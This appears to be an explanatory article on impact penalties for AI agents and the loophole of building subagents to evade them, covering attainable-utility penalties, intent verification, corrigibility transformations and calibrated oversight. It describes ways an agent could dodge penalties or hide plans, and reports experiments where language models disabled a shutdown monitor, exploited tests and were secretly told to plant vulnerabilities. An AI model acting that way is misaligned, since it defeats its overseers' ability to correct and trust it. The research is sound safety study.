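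Their most ambitious example uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is a large impact. Alice therefore calculates only the *x*-coordinate, and her reward and penalty apply only to worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no *y*-coordinate and misses, so giving the correct *x*-coordinate has a low impact. Bob calculates the *y*-coordinate on the assumption that Alice is off. Because both AIs are actually running, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

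As with the dam, a very large effect incurs almost no penalty because of what the comparison leaves out. Here, though, people chose what to leave out, and only for one particular effect. Armstrong and Levinstein say the method fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and see each other. Each robot would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and the robots' behavior would probably become undefined.

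## Repairs that count the systems an agent creates

The direct repair to AUP is to measure what the first agent, A, and its subagents could do together, instead of what A could do alone. A would then incur the same penalty for sending a subagent down the short corridor in Armstrong's gridworld as for walking down it.

### Subagents and boulders

To calculate the pair's power, a designer has to pick the subagent out from the rest of the world and list the policies it might follow. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows why this is hard. A subagent can be a brainless machine that only goes straight, or even a boulder that rolls past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Armstrong asks how a robot differs from the boulder and doesn't find an answer, since the robot's program fixes its path through the laws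 of physics, just as the boulder's momentum does.

A designer might answer that the robot could have had a different program. But if A can install one, A's attainable utility already includes that option. Pooled power adds something only when A can't redirect the machine, and then the designer has to decide which hypothetical changes to the machine count. Presumably changing a line of code would count and changing a boulder's direction wouldn't, but a motorized cart on rails is somewhere in between. Wherever the designer draws the line, A has a reason to build machines that the penalty ignores.

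Krakovna's auxiliary reward for leaving the starting state needs no definition of a subagent, but it treats a step to the left the same way as creating a subagent. A designer could also pool agent A's power with that of everything that moves, but this would include people, so A would be penalized for teaching someone to drive.

### Removing the inaction term

A reader of the illustrated post instead traced the loophole to the term Qᵢ(s, ∅), which cancels out a finished subagent's work, and asked what would happen if designers deleted it. The penalty would become Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a)|, and A would be penalized for the subagent's work on every turn, even while idle. But A would also be penalized for people's work. For example, if the auxiliary reward is the amount of wheat harvested by anyone, and a farmer is about to learn a better method, A would be penalized for the farmer's larger harvest.

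| What A does | Q for wheat | Penalty with the inaction term | Penalty without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the farmer learns the method | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Stops the farmer from learning it | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Burns the fields | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Without the inaction term, the order reverses and burning the fields becomes A's safest action. The reader predicted the second row and concluded that the penalty has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents.

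One commenter replied that the change would stop people from pursuing the auxiliary reward if the world is fully observable, but that it seemed a decent idea if the world is only partly observable. The commenter gave no reason. Presumably, the auxiliary rewards in a partly observable world would depend on what A observes, so people could farm where A can't see them. A subagent could also work where A can't see it.

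The reader thought designers would have to model responsibility explicitly. In the reader's example, Alice and Bob's son, Carl, breaks a vase. Whether Carl or his parents are responsible depends on many things, including his age, and people use complicated rules to decide such cases. The reader was encouraged that compact penalties work so well in simple environments, but expected complex environments to need measures that encode specific facts about them.

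Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is a red herring. His evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the environments where AUP has done well don't let an agent build another agent. He had described the underlying dilemma in 2018. A measure that counts every effect on the world gives the agent a reason to stop other people from having effects, but one that leaves out what others do gives it a reason to get them to cause the effects it would be penalized for. He tried to avoid this dilemma with AUP, which measures abilities instead of effects, but Armstrong's subagents bring back the second problem.

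### Checking what each action is for

Turner's 2018 version of AUP included a general rule against evasion, which he called intent verification. The agent's utility in that version lies between 0 and 1, and Turner divides each penalty by a budget based on the impact of making one paperclip. A scaled penalty above 1 exceeds any utility the agent could gain from an action, so a penalty of 1.01 effectively bans it.

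Intent verification gives this penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't strictly improve the agent's prospects for its original goal, compared with doing nothing. Turner reasoned that every step of an honest plan brings the goal closer, whereas steps that only lower the measured impact don't. He meant the rule to stop four kinds of trick:

- devices that detect which goal the agent is pursuing and show it matching observations
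- early actions that set up something to cancel a later penalty
- mechanisms that delay an impact until the penalty no longer covers it
- attempts to suppress people's reactions to the agent's plans, or to hide the plans from them

The rule needs actions to be small. If "go to the store and buy food" is a single action, the agent can include a step in it that evades the penalty. For such cases, Turner suggested allowing only actions that are best, or nearly best, for the original goal. The agent would follow the plan it would have followed without a penalty and stop when the impact became too large.

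Turner didn't apply the rule to Armstrong's constructions, which came later, but the results of doing so are easy to work out if each step takes a turn and the agent gains by finishing sooner.

| Step | Prospects for the task, compared with idling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add a part to an ordinary subagent | Better | Allowed |
| Program the subagent to step aside if A seeks an auxiliary reward | No better | Banned |
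| Add a part to a subagent that will wait one turn if finished early | The same | Banned |
| Block one's own way south | No better | Banned |
| Close the front door on the way to the store | No better | Banned |
| Brake for a pedestrian | Worse | Banned |

The rule does well in the first four rows. It lets A build a subagent but bans the restraints that would keep the measured power constant, so A would incur the ordinary AUP penalty for its new power. If A built the restraint into a part that the subagent needed anyway, the first version of the rule would miss it, but the stricter version would catch it because an unrestrained subagent would be better for the task.

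The last two rows show that the rule doesn't distinguish a precaution that does nothing for the task from a step that only hides an impact, so it bans both. Turner admitted that the rule might be too strict and preferred that to its being too lax, but strictness isn't the safer error when it stops an agent from braking.

The formula that Turner and colleagues published in 2019 doesn't include intent verification, and they don't appear to have explained why. Intent verification would conflict with Turner's 2020 redesign, which penalizes an agent for improving its prospects at its own task. Intent verification requires every action to improve those prospects, unless the action earns its reward at once.

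### Making every new agent correctable

Another way to deal with subagents is to let them be powerful but make sure that people can correct them. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no reason to avoid changes to that goal, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels. The transformation turns almost any goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

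1. The agent gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to do anything more elaborate to prevent one.
2. Its reward for an action becomes the Q-value that the original goal would give to the same action if the agent refused all updates. The agent considers only this immediate reward.
3. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

Suppose an agent can reach its target in five moves, but the route has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. A detour to a button that disables the requests makes the trip seven moves long. If we treat each route as one action and set γ to 0.9, δ to 0.1 and the reward at the target to 1, the values are as follows.

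| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 0.059 | 0.690 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 0.478 | 0.578 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and lets people shut it down.

This would be of little use if the agent then built a more capable agent that refused to shut down. Hudson uses the term "secondary agents" for everything an agent creates, everything those creations create, and so on. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and leads the agent to create only agents with recursively corrigible goals. To obtain such a goal, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its secondary agents. Otherwise it would prefer incorrigible ones, because people couldn't change them. Hudson then subtracts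 a penalty before applying the transformation:

R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ′ if a creates an agent that isn't recursively corrigible, and Q(s, a) otherwise

The penalty δ′ is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible Q-values, so no gain can outweigh it. According to the theorem, the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and causes no loss of performance until someone requests an update. Performance here is measured on the goal with the penalty already subtracted, so it doesn't include any loss on the original task from giving up an incorrigible helper that would have been the best tool for it.

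The proof is short because it assumes we already know which actions would create an incorrigible agent. Each of those actions carries a prohibitive penalty, so the agent never takes one. The difficulty in the boulder problem is now recognizing when a subagent is created, rather than measuring its power. Hudson leaves a full definition of the penalized actions outside the paper's scope and suggests approximating them, for the near term, as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That rule is usable in a machine-learning laboratory, but it wouldn't cover a robot that assembles another robot from parts over ten turns.

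The transformation wouldn't stop an agent from evading an impact penalty either. The agent would choose the same actions as under its original goal, and only whether it accepts updates would change. If building a subagent was the best plan under a task reward with an AUP penalty, it would still be the best plan after the transformation, provided the subagent was recursively corrigible. People could then shut the subagent down, but they would have to notice it first. Hudson similarly points out that agents in general can do a lot of damage before anyone requests an update, and suggests combining corrigibility with conservative methods such as AUP.

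None of Hudson's experiments includes secondary agents. In the two versions of a gridworld where a shutdown request could arrive, the chance of one was 90%. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version and 92% in the other, while agents trained in other ways did so in less than 10%. Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the exploit. When told in the prompt that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When given the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time but still exploited the tests in 92% of cases.

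### A command for creating agents

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives agents a dedicated command, "spawn", for creating other agents, and adds a list of all active subagents to the state of the world. By definition, every spawned agent inherits its maker's five goals in the same order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Subagents are therefore corrigible by construction. A machine an agent built with ordinary movements, or a program it wrote to a file for someone else to run, would not be on the list unless designers also treated those actions as spawning.

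The low-impact goal is a penalty on

(1/k) Σᵢ |E[uᵢ] now − E[uᵢ] after the action|

Here the k auxiliary functions uᵢ have values between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the states the agent considers possible. Nayebi presents this as an extension of AUP, but each uᵢ measures a property of the state, such as whether the off switch works. The formula has no maximum over what the agent could do, so a subagent's promise to help A on request wouldn't lower the penalty. In this respect it is closer to twenty billion questions. The formula also assumes that inaction leaves the world unchanged. If a person ate the sushi while the agent waited, the formula would penalize the agent for the change, which is the fault that the inaction baselines removed.

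The main theorem for many-step tasks limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an impact at any time in T rounds:

P(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

The error ε combines mistakes in the learned goals with mistakes in planning, and C depends on how far apart the goals' weights are. With no errors, the probability is zero.

The conditions of the theorem are very restrictive. The five weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅, and the safety margin for the impact goal must be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward. This margin is less than α₄, and B is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are each larger than α₄. The condition therefore requires 1 > 8γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a best-case limit of 1/3. Nayebi recommends clipping rewards when γ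 is higher, but clipping the task reward doesn't remove the four safety weights from B.

At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away is worth about 1% of an immediate one. An agent this short-sighted has almost nothing to gain from spending ten turns on a subagent, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agents for which subagents are a serious concern. A low γ also weakens the limit on failures. At γ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is about 5 × 10¹¹ for ten rounds, and ε · C would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the probability of failure under 1%. The proof adds up one agent's possible failures over time, so with many spawned agents, designers would have to add up the failures of each.

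Nayebi also considers agents whose goals an attacker has overwritten, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that breaks the rules if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A program that could always predict whether an agent will break the rules could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which is impossible. The same argument suggests that no program could compute Hudson's set of forbidden actions for every possible new agent. Designers could allow only the kinds of agents they know how to check, but Nayebi doubts that people would accept this limit.

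Nayebi instead proposes checking an agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps. As with a fixed-length rollout, a subagent that waited until the check ended would pass. The test described in the proof also declares an agent safe if its estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves one time in ten would usually pass, given enough samples for a good estimate.

### Calibrating the penalty for current models

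Language models don't come with Q-values for a set of auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to them by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models or any other program that outputs a number. The main agent assigns a utility U to each candidate action, and each overseer i gives the action a score qᵢ. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

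U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The weight λ is no longer fixed. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a safe decision lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe decisions to reverse the increase from one violation.

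The guarantee is that after n decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the system always choose the baseline action. If λ̄ were 3 and λ₀ were 0, the second term would be 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions. The guarantee makes no assumptions about which situations arise, and an adversary could even choose them. But the baseline action must never cause a loss, and at least one overseer must score every other candidate differently from the baseline.

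Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The baseline was the lowest-effort patch. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the expected share of solved issues if one ignored the overseers and chose at random between the most and least thorough patches, at a rate that produces the same share of vulnerable patches.

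| Setting | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The share of vulnerable patches stays close to the target, as the theory predicts. However, the overseers' scores add only about 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points to the share of solved issues, or one to four issues out of 300. The method also stayed near its targets with a single overseer, so hitting the target is mainly evidence that the updates to λ work. The updates kept the violation rate within about 2 points of the target even when the chance of secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, while the rate under an adaptive majority vote rose far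 above the target.

The second test used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels ethical violations such as theft and betrayal. In one game, an agent without oversight committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With α = 0.15, the rate was 12.7% and the reward 55.5. With α = 0.05, the rate was 6.2%, slightly above the target, and the reward fell to 39.5.

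The framework has no separate rule for subagents, so how it handles delegation has to be inferred. One advantage over AUP is that an overseer judges the proposed action directly, so it can object to a patch that would launch a second program, regardless of what that program would do for the agent. To evade the penalty, the agent would have to find a harmful action that every overseer scored exactly like the baseline. The guarantee wouldn't cover that action, and raising λ wouldn't deter the agent, because the penalty it multiplies would be zero.

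A subagent that was already running would break the other condition. The main agent could choose the baseline action from then on, with no penalty, while the subagent did damage. If the loss included that damage, the baseline would no longer be safe, and λ would keep rising without affecting the subagent. If the loss covered only the main agent's own actions, the damage wouldn't count.

Overman and Bayati allow for delay only in the feedback. If people report each loss at most D decisions late, the guaranteed limit after n decisions rises by D/n. A delay of 50 decisions would therefore add 16.7 percentage points to the limit after 300 decisions. Designers could treat slow damage as a late report if they could trace it to the decision that caused it and knew the longest possible delay. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati warn that it isn't well suited to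 extremely rare catastrophes.

They also tried four different baseline actions on the software issues, and the violation rate stayed within 1.1 points of the target each time. These issues were independent of one another, so the agent could not change what a later baseline would lead to. It could in the text adventures, where the baseline is whichever available action involves the fewest violations and the loss counts only violations beyond that minimum. An agent that steered the story into a situation where every option involved a betrayal could then betray someone without a loss.
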